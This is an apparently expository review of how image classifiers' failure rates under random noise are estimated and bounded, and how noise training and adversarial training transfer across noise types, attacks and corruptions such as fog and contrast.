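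Measuring a rate to within about 10% takes around 100 observed failures. For a rate of one in a billion, that means 100 billion draws per image. Webb and colleagues avoid this with multi-level splitting, which Kahn and Harris developed in 1951 to study how particles pass through matter. The method breaks one rare event into a series of common ones. For uniform noise in a ball, it works as follows:

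1. Draw N random perturbations and compute the score s for each. Nearly all scores are negative, so the label does not change.
2. Find the level that the highest tenth of the scores reach.
3. Discard the other nine tenths and duplicate survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy through M small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the ball or takes s below the level. This spreads the copies over the part of the ball above the level.
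5. Repeat from step 2 with the new scores until the level reaches 0, where errors begin.

The failure rate is the product of the shares that passed each level. If one tenth pass at each of nine levels, the failure rate is one in a billion. With N = 10,000 and M = 1,000, as in their main experiment, estimating this rate takes about 90 million evaluations of the network, roughly a thousandth of what plain sampling needs. The statistical error would be about 9% if the random steps made the copies fully independent, but they do so only approximately.

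Webb and colleagues checked the method on a small collision-detection network with 500 safety properties that had already been formally verified or refuted. Of these, 172 could be violated. Splitting found a violation for all 172, typically in about three seconds, while plain sampling with 10 billion draws took about three minutes and missed eight. On a CIFAR-100 network with about two million parameters, the two methods' estimates agreed wherever failures were common enough for both to measure.

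If there are no errors in the ball, the level never reaches 0. The algorithm therefore stops and returns zero once its estimate falls below a chosen floor. This result is statistical, so it does not prove that the ball contains no errors.

### Proving a bound on the failure rate

*PROVEN* (Weng, Chen and colleagues, 2018) provides guarantees instead of estimates. It builds on worst-case verification methods, which find a linear function A·x + b that is a lower bound on the network's margin (the score of the predicted class minus that of a rival class) everywhere in the ball. Let μ be the value of this function at the clean image. An L∞ change of size ε can lower the function by at most ε‖A‖₁, so the rival class cannot outscore the predicted class if μ exceeds ε‖A‖₁.

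If the noise is independent and symmetric in each coordinate and never larger than ε, Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(margin > 0) ≥ 1 − exp(−μ² / (2ε²‖A‖₂²))

A 99.99% guarantee requires μ to be at least 4.3·ε‖A‖₂. If A has equal weights on 3,072 coordinates, ‖A‖₁ is 55 times ‖A‖₂, so for a fixed A the probabilistic guarantee would cover a radius about 13 times as large as the worst-case one.

The measured gains were much smaller. With the better of two bounding techniques, the certified radius grew by 76% for a two-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, and by 16% for a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, from 0.00228 to 0.00264. Both CIFAR-10 radii are less than one intensity step. Lowering the required probability from 99.99% to 5% raised the larger CIFAR-10 radius only to 0.00265, so the probability requirement was evidently not limiting it. The likely cause is the linear function,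 which has to remain a valid bound over the whole ball and becomes looser as the ball grows.

A newer bound comes from Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*. They derive the noise distribution from a distance measure, which yields Laplace noise for L1 and Gaussian noise for squared L2, as in the usual pairing. Their lower bound on probabilistic robustness contains an entropy and a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), but most of its terms cancel. What remains is Markov's inequality:

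failure rate ≤ (average loss under the noise) / (smallest loss at any error)

With the usual cross-entropy loss, an error has a loss of at least ln 2, or about 0.69. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network of Rice and colleagues had an average loss of 0.453 under noise, so the bound only limits its average failure rate to at most 65%. Robey and colleagues measured a failure rate of about 9% for their own ordinary network in a similar L∞ ball. The bound may still be useful as a training objective, but it is too loose to certify that failures are rare.

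### Error rates across nine norms

Testers also have to choose a norm and a budget. Siedel and colleagues, who study random p-norm corruptions, average over many settings instead of choosing one. Their first metric is the mean error rate over nine values of p (0, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 50, 200 and ∞) with ten budgets each, 90 settings in all. On CIFAR-10, a DenseNet (a convolutional network with densely linked layers) had a mean error of 28.16% after standard training, compared with 5.37% on clean images.

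Siedel and colleagues found that training on any of the nine norms other than L0 helped against all the others except L0, and they conclude that random corruptions with p above 0 are largely redundant. The average over all nine therefore gives dense noise eight times the weight of sparse noise.

Their second metric, the imperceptible corruption error, covers changes that people can hardly see:

iCE = Σ(Eᵢ − E_clean) / (n · E_clean)

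Here Eᵢ is the error rate under corruption i, E_clean is the clean error rate and n is the number of corruptions. There are six corruptions for CIFAR-10, including L2 noise of length 0.5 and L∞ noise of 0.01. Siedel and colleagues chose the corruption sizes by looking at a small set of the most strongly corrupted images.

The standard DenseNet had an iCE of 17.2%, which is a relative increase. Its error rate rose from 5.37% to about 6.3%, or roughly nine more errors per thousand images. This small rise contradicts the impression that random noise at the scale of the usual attack budgets doesn't affect ordinary networks. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the same design had an iCE of only 1.4%.

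Dividing by the clean error can reverse a comparison. When trained with RandAugment, which randomly alters the training images, the DenseNet had a clean error of 4.59% and an iCE of 19.0%. By this metric it looks more fragile than the standard network, but its error rate rose by 0.87 percentage points, less than the standard network's 0.92.

The six corruptions are also more alike than one would expect from their norms. Their budgets, converted to L2 length, range only from about 0.3 to 0.6. For a classifier that responds the same way to all dense noise of equal L2 length, the six corruptions would effectively be the same test.

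### A budget from the distance between classes

In the 2022 paper, Siedel and colleagues had derived the budget from the data instead of from human perception. They measured the smallest distance between any two images of different classes and took half of it as ε. Balls of this radius around images of different classes cannot overlap, so in principle a classifier could label every point in them correctly. Any accuracy lost to noise at this level is then avoidable, and the metric gives that loss as a share of clean accuracy:

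MSCR = (accuracy in noise − clean accuracy) / clean accuracy

The name stands for minimal separation corruption robustness. A value of −0.05 means that noise cost the classifier 5% of its clean accuracy.

The smallest L∞ distance between classes in CIFAR-10 is 0.212. Half of that gives a budget of 0.106, or 27 of 255 intensity steps, which is more than three times the usual attack budget. Uniform noise of that size has a typical L2 length of 3.4, so it is large enough to see, unlike the iCE corruptions.

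This budget is appealing because nobody has to judge what people can perceive. However, it depends on the closest pair of images, so adding images to the dataset can lower it but never raise it, and one duplicated image with two labels would bring it to zero. It also doesn't reflect how much noise a camera produces, so the result measures how well a classifier uses the available separation, not how often it will fail in use.

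### When nobody knows the noise distribution

A failure rate is only as meaningful as the noise distribution used to compute it, and it can be extremely sensitive to the noise level. For the linear classifier with its boundary at 0.23, doubling the typical length of Gaussian noise from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the failure rate by more than 10¹⁰⁰. A small mistake about the sensor's noise can therefore distort the failure rate more than an imprecise estimator would.

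In work that first appeared in November 2025, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, object that earlier studies all assume a known distribution. Testers are supposed to justify one for each application but rarely can. Wang and colleagues instead define robustness as the lowest value over a whole set Ω of admissible distributions inside the ball:

NPPR(x) = inf over ω in Ω of P over δ from ω of (f(x + δ) = y)

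The average of this value over images lies between adversarial robustness and probabilistic robustness under any single distribution in Ω. It equals adversarial robustness if Ω includes distributions that put all their probability on one perturbation, chosen separately for each image. Evaluators therefore have to choose Ω instead of a single distribution.

To estimate the value, Wang and colleagues train a mixture of Gaussian distributions to cause errors in a fixed classifier. The mixture generates perturbations at low resolution, which the method enlarges by smooth interpolation and squeezes into the ball. It learns on training images, and random draws on test images then give the failure rate. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, these shares of correctly classified images kept their label in L∞ balls of three sizes:

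| Source of the perturbations | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.71% | 99.30% | 97.26% |
| Learned, same distribution for all images | 97.51% | 91.10% | 73.25% |
| Learned, depends on the label | 95.57% | 86.51% | 64.88% |
| Learned, depends on the image | 98.67% | 95.01% | 84.17% |
| Learned, depends on image and label | 96.77% | 90.98% | 76.27% |
| PGD attack | 34.91% | 6.33% | 0.05% |

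At 8/255, the label-dependent distribution causes errors about 19 times as often as uniform noise. The familiar noise models differ much less from each other. In a separate comparison at 16/255, the same network kept 95.28% of its labels under Gaussian noise, 97.21% under uniform noise and 95.13% under Laplace noise. Those models usually draw each coordinate independently, whereas the learned perturbations vary smoothly across the image, which probably explains much of their higher error rate. If so, the assumption that neighbouring pixels err independently matters more than the choice between Gaussian and Laplace noise.

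The estimates are less conservative than Wang and colleagues suggest. Distributions that can depend on both image and label include those that depend only on the label, so the true minimum robustness for the joint version cannot be higher than for the label-only version. Yet the estimate at 16/255 is 76.27% for the joint version and 64.88% for the label-only version. The training evidently did not find the joint minimum, and the main comparison of 12 networks uses the joint version. Any distribution that the method finds gives only an upper limit on the minimum, so the true minimum could be lower, and a safety case needs a lower limit.

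The row for the distribution that is the same for all images comes closest to describing a real sensor, because a camera's noise does not depend on the correct label or on a network's weaknesses. However, the method still chose that distribution to cause errors in this particular classifier. To turn the result into a plausible worst case for a camera, a tester would have to limit Ω using measurements of real noise.

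### Attackers do not draw at random

The security objection is that an attacker picks the perturbation, so the share of harmful ones hardly matters. Webb and colleagues accept that the distance to the closest error may matter more than how common errors are when there is an effective adversary. They also write that their method may miss errors in regions whose probability is below its minimum threshold.

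In one experiment, they set the floor at e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. The linear classifier with its boundary at 0.23 has a failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁶⁵ in the usual L2 ball, which is below that floor, so their algorithm would return zero for it even though an attacker can easily find an error there.

Wang and colleagues reply that some attackers are unsophisticated and simply try random noise, and that their measure complements adversarial robustness without replacing it. The second point is sound, but the first is weaker because such an attacker can keep trying. If each draw has a 1% chance of causing a failure, 300 attempts are usually enough to find one. An attacker who knows nothing about the network can therefore get it to misclassify an image that counts as robust under ProbAcc(0.01). To protect against random attackers, the tolerance has to be well below one divided by the number of attempts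 they can make. For a system that accepts millions of queries, checking a tolerance that small requires the rare-event methods.

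## Does training on one kind of perturbation protect against another?

Training experiments compare the three views directly. If noise errors and adversarial examples are the same failure, training on noise should make a network harder to attack, and adversarial training should reduce its errors in noise. If random noise and attacks test different properties, training may improve one property without changing the other. Those who want a failure rate under random noise have the more practical concern of whether a lower rate under the training noise carries over to other kinds of noise.

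### From one noise to another

Siedel and colleagues trained three convolutional networks (a WideResNet, a DenseNet and a ResNeXt) on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same image format with 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet. Some networks trained on noise from a single norm ball (L0, L0.5, L1, L2, L50 or L∞), and others on one of three random mixtures. C1 draws from nine norms at ten strengths each, C2 from only L0, L2 and L∞ at ten strengths each, and C3 from all nine norms at only the five weakest strengths.

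They tested each network on their 90 settings of random p-norm noise and on 19 common corruptions such as blur, fog and compression. Four of the 19 are kinds of pixel noise. They report the average error over all 19 corruptions and over the 15 that are not noise, from which the average for the four noise types can be calculated. The table shows errors in per cent for the DenseNet on CIFAR-100, using the stronger of the two settings for each norm. The L2 lengths come from the formula for typical norms.

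| Training noise | L2 length | Clean images | Four noise types | 15 other corruptions | Random p-norm noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 23.2 | 70.6 | 46.2 | 53.7 |
| L0, 3% of coordinates | 5.5 | 23.6 | 56.4 | 44.8 | 47.3 |
| L0.5, radius 150,000 | 2.4 | 26.4 | 39.2 | 44.2 | 33.8 |
| L1, radius 100 | 2.6 | 29.1 | 43.2 | 46.3 | 34.1 |
| L2, radius 2.5 | 2.5 | 29.0 | 46.1 | 46.4 | 35.1 |
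| L50, radius 0.08 | 2.3 | 29.0 | 48.3 | 46.7 | 36.4 |
| L∞, radius 0.04 | 1.3 | 28.9 | 50.1 | 47.0 | 37.4 |
| Mixture C1 | varies | 27.5 | 31.4 | 41.9 | 29.7 |
| Mixture C2 | varies | 26.0 | 30.2 | 41.8 | 28.4 |
| Mixture C3 | varies | 24.6 | 34.9 | 41.7 | 29.9 |

Training on a single norm reduced error on the noise types by 14 to 31 points, but reduced error on the other corruptions by at most 2 points. Training on L1, L2, L50 or L∞ noise slightly increased error on the other corruptions. On Tiny ImageNet, averaged over the three designs, the increase was 0.8 points for L2 noise and 2.2 points for L∞ noise. An improvement in the overall corruption score can therefore come almost entirely from the noise types in the benchmark.

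L0 noise behaved differently from the rest. Training on it protected mainly against L0 noise, and training on any other single norm gave little protection against it. Siedel and colleagues attribute this to the small overlap between the L0 ball and the others, but the strength of the noise may also matter. The L0 noise in their tests replaced 0.5% to 12% of coordinates, giving perturbations with L2 lengths of about 2.3 to 11. The dense training noises in the table had L2 lengths of at most 2.6, so most of the L0 tests used larger perturbations than those networks were trained on.

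Results from Ford and colleagues support this explanation and suggest that dense noise can protect against sparse noise if it is strong enough. They trained an ImageNet network on Gaussian noise with σ drawn between 0 and 0.4, much stronger than any of the single-norm noises above. Its accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% under Gaussian noise and by about as much under impulse noise, from 38.0% to 66.4%.

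Among the dense noises, lower values of p worked better. Averaged over all designs and datasets, L0.5 and L1 training protected against L∞ noise better than L∞ training did. The table shows the same order, though the L∞ noise had only half the L2 length of the others. This shorter length cannot fully explain the L∞ network's weaker results, because it lost as much clean accuracy as the networks trained on longer noise. L1, L2 and L50 noise, which had similar lengths, gave similar results. L0.5 noise gave the most benefit relative to the clean accuracy lost, which was only 3.1 points. Siedel and colleagues recommend repeated runs in future work to account for randomness in training, so differences of about a point mean little.

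The mixtures did best. C2 reduced the error on other corruptions by 4.4 points, more than any single norm in the table. The variety of norms might explain this, but the mixtures also vary the strength of the noise, whereas each single-norm network was trained at one radius. Siedel and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, for the finding that training on one type of noise overfits to both its type and its level. Training on a mixture of strengths within one norm would show how much of the benefit comes from mixing norms.

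Training on noise can also undo part of what other training methods achieve. TrivialAugment, which applies a randomly chosen image transformation to each training image, gave the CIFAR-100 DenseNet an error of 55% on the noise types and 33% on the other corruptions. Adding mixture C1 reduced the error on noise to 28% but raised the error on the other corruptions to 37%. With AugMix, which blends several transformed versions of an image, adding C2 reduced the error on noise from 46% to 29% and left the error on the other corruptions unchanged.

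For anyone who needs a failure rate, these results are reassuring about dense noise, because training on one distribution helps with others. They also show that a low failure rate under dense noise is weak evidence of a low rate under sparse noise or fog. They do not help to choose between the other two views, because the experiments did not include attacks.

### From noise to attacks, and from attacks to noise

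*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025; revised May 2026) is the largest comparison that includes attacks. It covers 229 models on seven datasets and scores each model on clean images, under attack and in random noise. The table gives results in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Uniform-noise training and PGD training both used an L∞ radius of 8/255, which the benchmark rounds to 0.03.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Probabilistic robustness at 0.03 | Probabilistic robustness at 0.12 |
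|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9 | 0 | 97.6 | 47.1 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2 | 0 | 99.1 | 70.5 |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.9 | 0 | 98.7 | 68.3 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8 | 46.3 | 99.6 | 94.9 |

Uniform-noise training cut the failure rate at radius 0.03 from 2.4% to 0.9%, but the model still misclassified every image under AutoAttack. PGD training protected against both attacks and noise. The five other forms of adversarial training in the benchmark gave similar results, with 45% to 49% accuracy under AutoAttack and at least 93% probabilistic robustness at radius 0.12. Protection therefore transfers mainly from adversarial training to noise. Siedel and colleagues cite *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) among the evidence that there is only limited transfer between robustness to attacks and robustness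 to corruptions.

Robey and colleagues' method, which trains on the worst losses among 20 random draws, had 33% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps, but 0% under both AutoAttack and an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses a different loss. A tester who used only PGD would have concluded that training on random samples gives substantial protection against attacks.

The noise-trained network's score of zero is strong evidence that noise at a given radius does not predict the outcome of attacks at the same radius. It is weaker evidence against the one-failure view, because a network would also score zero if training had moved its boundary several times farther away but still not far enough. A linear classifier with random weights needs an L2 adversarial distance of about 1.4 to withstand L∞ attacks of 8/255. A boundary at that distance would be 20 standard deviations away even under uniform noise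 of radius 0.12, the strongest in the benchmark, so the noise would cause no measurable errors. The noise-trained network failed on 30% of draws of this noise, so the one-failure view also predicts that it would do badly against these attacks.

With stronger training noise, Ford and colleagues did find a moderate gain in adversarial robustness, though a smaller one than from adversarial training.

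### Does adversarial training give noise robustness for free?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training generally also produces robustness to random noise, and suggest that separate methods for it may have little practical use. However, their probabilistic robustness scores count only images that the network classifies correctly when clean. They argue that it makes no sense to call a network robust on an image it gets wrong. This is reasonable for a measure of stability, but it means the scores don't reflect the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training.

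Multiplying each score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images on which the network is right both without noise and with it, averaged over noise draws:

| Network and training | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.08 | Radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 92.6 | 72.3 | 44.6 |
| ResNet-18, uniform noise | 93.3 | 85.6 | 66.4 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial (PGD) | 83.5 | 82.1 | 79.5 |
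| ViT-L, ordinary | 97.8 | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| ViT-L, uniform noise | 97.5 | 95.2 | 89.1 |
| ViT-L, adversarial (PGD) | 87.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |

By this measure, noise training is ten points better than adversarial training for the ResNet-18 at the radius used to train both. Adversarial training does better only when the noise is about three times as strong. For ViT-L, a large pretrained vision transformer, adversarial training is worse than ordinary training at all three radii. A manufacturer concerned with a camera's overall failure rate would therefore usually choose noise training. It is also faster. For the ResNet-18, noise training took 3 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training images), compared with 30 for PGD training.

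The benchmark also reports how much lower noise robustness is on test images than on training images. For the ResNet-18 at radius 0.03, the gap is 11.4 points after PGD training and 4.8 after uniform-noise training. The PGD-trained network scored 99.6% on test images, so an 11.4-point gap would put its score on training images above 100%. The gaps must therefore use a different base from the scores, probably all images instead of only those classified correctly.

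### Equal radii, unequal noise

PRBench also includes Gaussian and Laplace noise, confined to the same L∞ radius as the uniform noise. Both lower robustness more than uniform noise does. At a radius of 0.08, the ordinary ResNet-18 has a probabilistic robustness of 76.2% under uniform noise, 61.9% under Gaussian noise and 61.0% under Laplace noise.

Most of this difference disappears if the noises are compared by L2 length. Suppose that Gaussian noise has a standard deviation equal to the radius γ and that values beyond ±γ are clipped to the limit. The clipped noise then has a standard deviation of 0.72γ, compared with 0.58γ for uniform noise, so Gaussian noise of radius 0.08 should match uniform noise of radius 0.10. The published scores agree closely with this:

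| Training of the ResNet-18 | Gaussian noise, radius 0.08 | Uniform noise, radius 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61.9 | 61.7 |
| Uniform noise | 82.5 | 82.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 92.2 | 92.1 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 96.7 | 96.6 |

Laplace noise with a scale equal to the radius, clipped in the same way, has a standard deviation of 0.73γ, which would explain why its scores are slightly below the Gaussian ones. The match is inferred from the scores, but it holds for all four networks, which suggests that they respond to the length of dense noise and hardly at all to its shape.

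The same difference in length affects the training comparison. At a radius of 8/255, uniform training noise has an L2 length of 1.0, and clipped Gaussian noise would have a length of 1.25. Under uniform noise of radius 0.12, the Gaussian-trained network kept 85.3% of its correct labels, compared with 70.5% for the uniform-trained network. The greater length of the Gaussian noise may explain this gap, so a fair test would train both networks on noise of equal length.

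### Why noise training depends on length and adversarial training on the norm

A short calculation accounts for much of this pattern. Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026), in *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, expand the loss around a clean image to second order. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the average loss is approximately

L(x) + (σ²/2) · Tr(H)

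where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its trace, Tr(H), adds up the curvature along every coordinate. The slope of the loss drops out because positive and negative changes cancel. The calculation uses only the mean and variance of the noise, so uniform and Laplace noise of the same variance give the same result. To second order, then, training on any of these noises penalises the same thing, and the norm in the usual pairing makes no difference. Differences in shape enter only through higher-order terms, which matter more for noises with large outliers, such as L0.5 noise.

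For an attacker with a small budget ε in the Lp norm, the maximum loss is approximately

L(x) + ε · ‖∇L‖_p′

where 1/p + 1/p′ = 1. The attacker can choose the direction, so the slope no longer cancels. The penalty also depends on the norm: adversarial training in L∞ penalises the L1 norm of the gradient, and adversarial training in L2 penalises its L2 norm.

A two-class linear classifier with weights w and logistic loss shows how much the penalties differ in size. Let P be the probability it assigns to the correct class. The L2 attack adds ε(1 − P)‖w‖₂ to the loss. Gaussian noise of the same typical length, with σ = ε/√d, adds (ε²/2d)·P(1 − P)‖w‖₂². If ε‖w‖₂ = 1 and P is close to 1, the attack's penalty is about 2d times as large, or roughly 6,000 times for CIFAR-10. Both penalties favour smaller weights, which is consistent with the one-failure view, but at equal length the noise has almost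 no effect.

The noise penalty grows with the square of the noise's length. Noise at σ = 0.1 is eleven times as long as the usual L2 budget, so its penalty is about 120 times that of noise at the budget. This fits the moderate gains that Ford and colleagues found from training on strong noise, and the failure of weak noise in PRBench. The approximation becomes unreliable for large perturbations, so it predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

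### From noise and attacks to fog, blur and contrast

Ford and colleagues also tested whether either kind of training helps with other corruptions. They compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and with two networks trained on Gaussian noise, whose σ varied between 0 and a maximum. These are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five severities:

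| Corruption | Ordinary | Adversarial | Gaussian, σ up to 0.1 | Gaussian, σ up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 84.6 |
| Impulse noise | 53.3 | 68.8 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| Pixelation | 74.0 | 85.3 | 89.0 | 81.2 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 82.9 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 | 51.8 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| Average of all corruptions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 | 74.7 |

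Adversarial training and the weaker Gaussian noise gave nearly the same average, and they helped and hurt largely on the same corruptions. Both raised accuracy on noise, pixelation and compression, and both lowered it severely on fog and contrast. At the highest severity of the contrast corruption, accuracy fell from 86% for the ordinary network to 55% after adversarial training and 19% after Gaussian training with σ up to 0.1. Adversarial training did better on blur. It left accuracy on motion blur at 81%, while Gaussian training lowered it to 72%, though both methods raised accuracy on glass blur from 51% to about 80%.

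*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin et al., 2019) explains this pattern by frequency. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies represent gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies represent edges and fine texture. Fog and contrast changes are concentrated at low frequencies. An ordinary network is highly sensitive to added perturbations at all but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian noise training and adversarial training both make the network much more robust at high frequencies but less robust at the lowest.

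The frequency content of noise may explain why training on it helps with blur but not with fog. Independent pixel noise has, on average, the same energy at every frequency, whatever the distribution at each pixel. Natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies, so the noise obscures fine detail first, and a network trained on it has to rely on the broad patterns that remain. Such a network can cope with many kinds of blur, which also removes fine detail, but fog disturbs the broad patterns it depends on. The same reasoning applies to Gaussian, Laplace and uniform noise, which is another reason to expect dense noises to give similar results in training.

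Frequency is not the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency perturbations can fail to protect against low-frequency corruptions. Yin and colleagues randomly perturbed the low-frequency components of training images. According to *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021), this did not improve robustness to low-frequency corruptions and made performance on fog worse. The paper suggests that such perturbations destroy the natural statistics of the images. The frequency account therefore describes where existing methods gain and lose robustness, but not how to fix the losses.

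A contrast change also lies far outside the usual norm balls. Halving the contrast of a CIFAR-10 image with evenly distributed pixel values changes it by an L2 distance of about 8, or 16 times the usual budget. Results about attacks or random noise inside the ball therefore don't apply to such a change.

Noise training and adversarial training have similar effects, which suggests that they change a network in related ways and gives the one-failure view some support. The drops in accuracy on fog and contrast limit that view to errors from pixel-by-pixel changes, and Ford and colleagues themselves call the relation to other corruptions more complicated. A network can also have a lower failure rate in every noise test and still be more dangerous to use in fog, so those who measure failure rates have reason for caution too.

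### Alternating clean and noisy images

The harm from noise training depends partly on how much noise the network receives and when. In a study from July 2026, Wiemann and colleagues alternated between clean and noisy training, with one noisy epoch after every five clean ones. They also scaled down the network's updates during noisy epochs to 40% of the typical size in the last clean epoch. On CIFAR-100, a WideResNet gave these errors in per cent:

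| Training | Clean images | All corruptions | Corruptions other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 25.7 | 52.6 | 47.1 |
| Alternating with Gaussian noise | 24.9 | 47.5 | 43.2 |
| Alternating with impulse noise | 24.8 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| AugMix | 25.2 | 36.9 | 34.6 |
| AugMix, alternating with Gaussian noise | 24.9 | 35.3 | 33.9 |

Unlike the dense single-norm noises of Siedel and colleagues, alternating Gaussian noise reduced errors on the other corruptions by almost 4 points and slightly improved clean accuracy. Impulse noise reduced errors on other corruptions about as much as on noise. However, AugMix alone reduced errors far more than either noise, and adding Gaussian noise to it reduced them by only another 1.6 points.

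Alternation reduces the conflict between clean accuracy and robustness but does not remove it. The benefit to clean accuracy disappears when the noise has more influence. As Wiemann and colleagues raised the size of the noisy updates from 20% to 200% of the clean ones, the Gaussian-trained network's corruption error fell from 47.2% to 43.5%, while its clean error rose from 25.0% to 26.9%. With no scaling, the clean error reached 27.6%.

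Their calculation for impulse noise has an extra term. If the noise replaces each coordinate with probability q, the average loss is approximately

L(x) + q · (½ − x)·∇L + (q/2) · Σ Hᵢᵢ(½ − xᵢ + xᵢ²)

where ½ is mid-grey. The middle term appears because impulse noise, unlike Gaussian noise before clipping, changes the average image. Wiemann and colleagues interpret it as a penalty on the size of the gradient. But it can be positive or negative, and it measures only how fast the loss rises as the image fades towards grey. Averaged over many draws, impulse noise does fade the image in this way, by a share q. Training on strong impulse noise therefore includes some training on reduced contrast, which Gaussian training lacks. The expansion is less trustworthy here than for weak Gaussian noise, since a replaced pixel can change by the full intensity range and q reaches 0.65 in some of their experiments.

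They also conclude that convolutional networks benefit more from impulse noise and vision transformers more from Gaussian noise. Their ImageNet results mostly agree. For a ResNet-50, impulse noise reduced the corruption error by 1.8 points and Gaussian noise by 0.9. For a vision transformer, impulse noise reduced it by 1.8 points and Gaussian noise by 3.4. But on CIFAR-100, Gaussian noise gave the WideResNet, which is also convolutional, a lower corruption error than impulse noise did with all five training methods they tried. Which noise works better seems to depend on the dataset and training set-up as well as the design of the network.

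These experiments test corruptions and changes of image style, not attacks. They are relevant to the three views mainly because they show that the effect of a noise depends on its schedule and strength. One training run with one noise is therefore poor evidence about what training with the corresponding norm can achieve.

### Training directly for probabilistic robustness

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (PAT), a September 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, shows that one network can be more robust to noise than another but less robust to attacks, even when both are adversarially trained. PAT replaces the search for the worst perturbation with random sampling that favours harmful ones. The sampler starts from a random image. At each step, it adds Gaussian noise, then moves in a direction that raises the loss and reduces the squared L2 distance to the original image. The network trains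 on the resulting images, with slightly less weight on those with the highest loss.

The table compares PAT with other methods. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns give probabilistic robustness at two perturbation scales.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Scale 0.1 | Scale 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.8 | 0 | 49.8 | 16.4 |
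| | One-step attack | 87.2 | 0.01 | 88.9 | 59.9 |
| | PGD | 82.0 | 45.8 | 95.3 | 77.0 |
| | PAT | 82.4 | 32.5 | 95.5 | 80.6 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | PGD | 49.6 | 24.0 | 92.1 | 59.0 |
| | MART | 42.6 | 24.7 | 92.0 | 66.5 |
| | PAT | 50.0 | 17.3 | 92.3 | 67.1 |

On CIFAR-10, PAT was 3.6 points better than PGD training in the strongest noise but 13 points worse under attack. On CIFAR-100, PAT scored only slightly better in noise than MART, a form of adversarial training that puts extra weight on misclassified images, but kept much more clean accuracy. The difference between noise and attack results was even clearer for training on the one-step attack, which raised probabilistic robustness at scale 0.1 from 50% to 89% but gave almost no protection against PGD.

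Zhang and colleagues attribute part of PAT's advantage to giving less weight to images with high loss. The weights are proportional to exp(−β · loss). With their example value of β = 0.001, an image whose loss is higher by 5 gets only 0.5% less weight, so the weighting is almost uniform. When they removed the weighting, the CIFAR-100 WideResNet's score at scale 0.2 fell from 67.1% to 64.0%, but a ResNet-18 on the same data scored 59.8% with and without it. Variation between training runs could explain the WideResNet's drop. The sampling method is a more likely source of PAT's advantage over PGD training.

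PAT is useful evidence for the view that noise and attacks test different things, because a developer who selected models by their noise scores would have chosen the one that is easier to attack. Supporters of the one-failure view can reply that the noise error rate is supposed to track the L2 distance to the boundary. PAT limits its perturbations by L2 distance, whereas attacks on CIFAR-10 usually have an L∞ budget. If the PGD scores follow that convention, PAT may have moved the boundary further away in L2 while leaving it closer in L∞. Measuring the L2 adversarial distance of both networks would settle this.

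## Is impulse noise a fair stand-in for attacks that change few pixels?

Networks trained on dense noise gained little protection against L0 noise, so L0 needs separate treatment. Impulse noise and L0 attacks both leave most of the image alone and can change the rest by any amount. But in impulse noise the coordinates and their new values are random, while an attacker chooses both to cause an error.

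### What an L0 budget counts

A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 colour values, and papers count changes in either unit. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026), a paper on sparse attacks (attacks that change few pixels), counts pixels and lets each one take any colour. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) counts single colour values. Impulse noise can also replace either whole pixels or single colour values, and the L0 noise of Siedel and colleagues replaces single values.

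| Setting | Colour values replaced | Pixels affected |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on 3% of pixels | 92 | 31 |
| Noise on 3% of colour values | 92 | 89 |
| Noise on 12% of colour values, the strongest L0 noise of Siedel and colleagues | 369 | 326 |
| Attack with a budget of 20 pixels | up to 60 | up to 20 |
| Attack with a budget of 24 colour values | up to 24 | up to 24 |

An attack that changes few colour values does not necessarily change few pixels, and vice versa. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared attacks on single colour values with attacks on whole pixels. It found that the first kind had better control over the number of values changed, while the second changed fewer pixels. It argues that a real attack should limit the number of pixels it changes, because real images are two-dimensional.

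An attack budget is also a hard limit, while a noise level usually sets an average. If noise replaces each colour value with a probability of 3%, the number replaced averages 92 with a standard deviation of 9.5. About half of all draws exceed a budget of 92, and covering 99% of them requires a budget of about 114. The relative variation is larger at the smaller budgets that attackers use, where noise that replaces 20 pixels on average often replaces 15 or 25.

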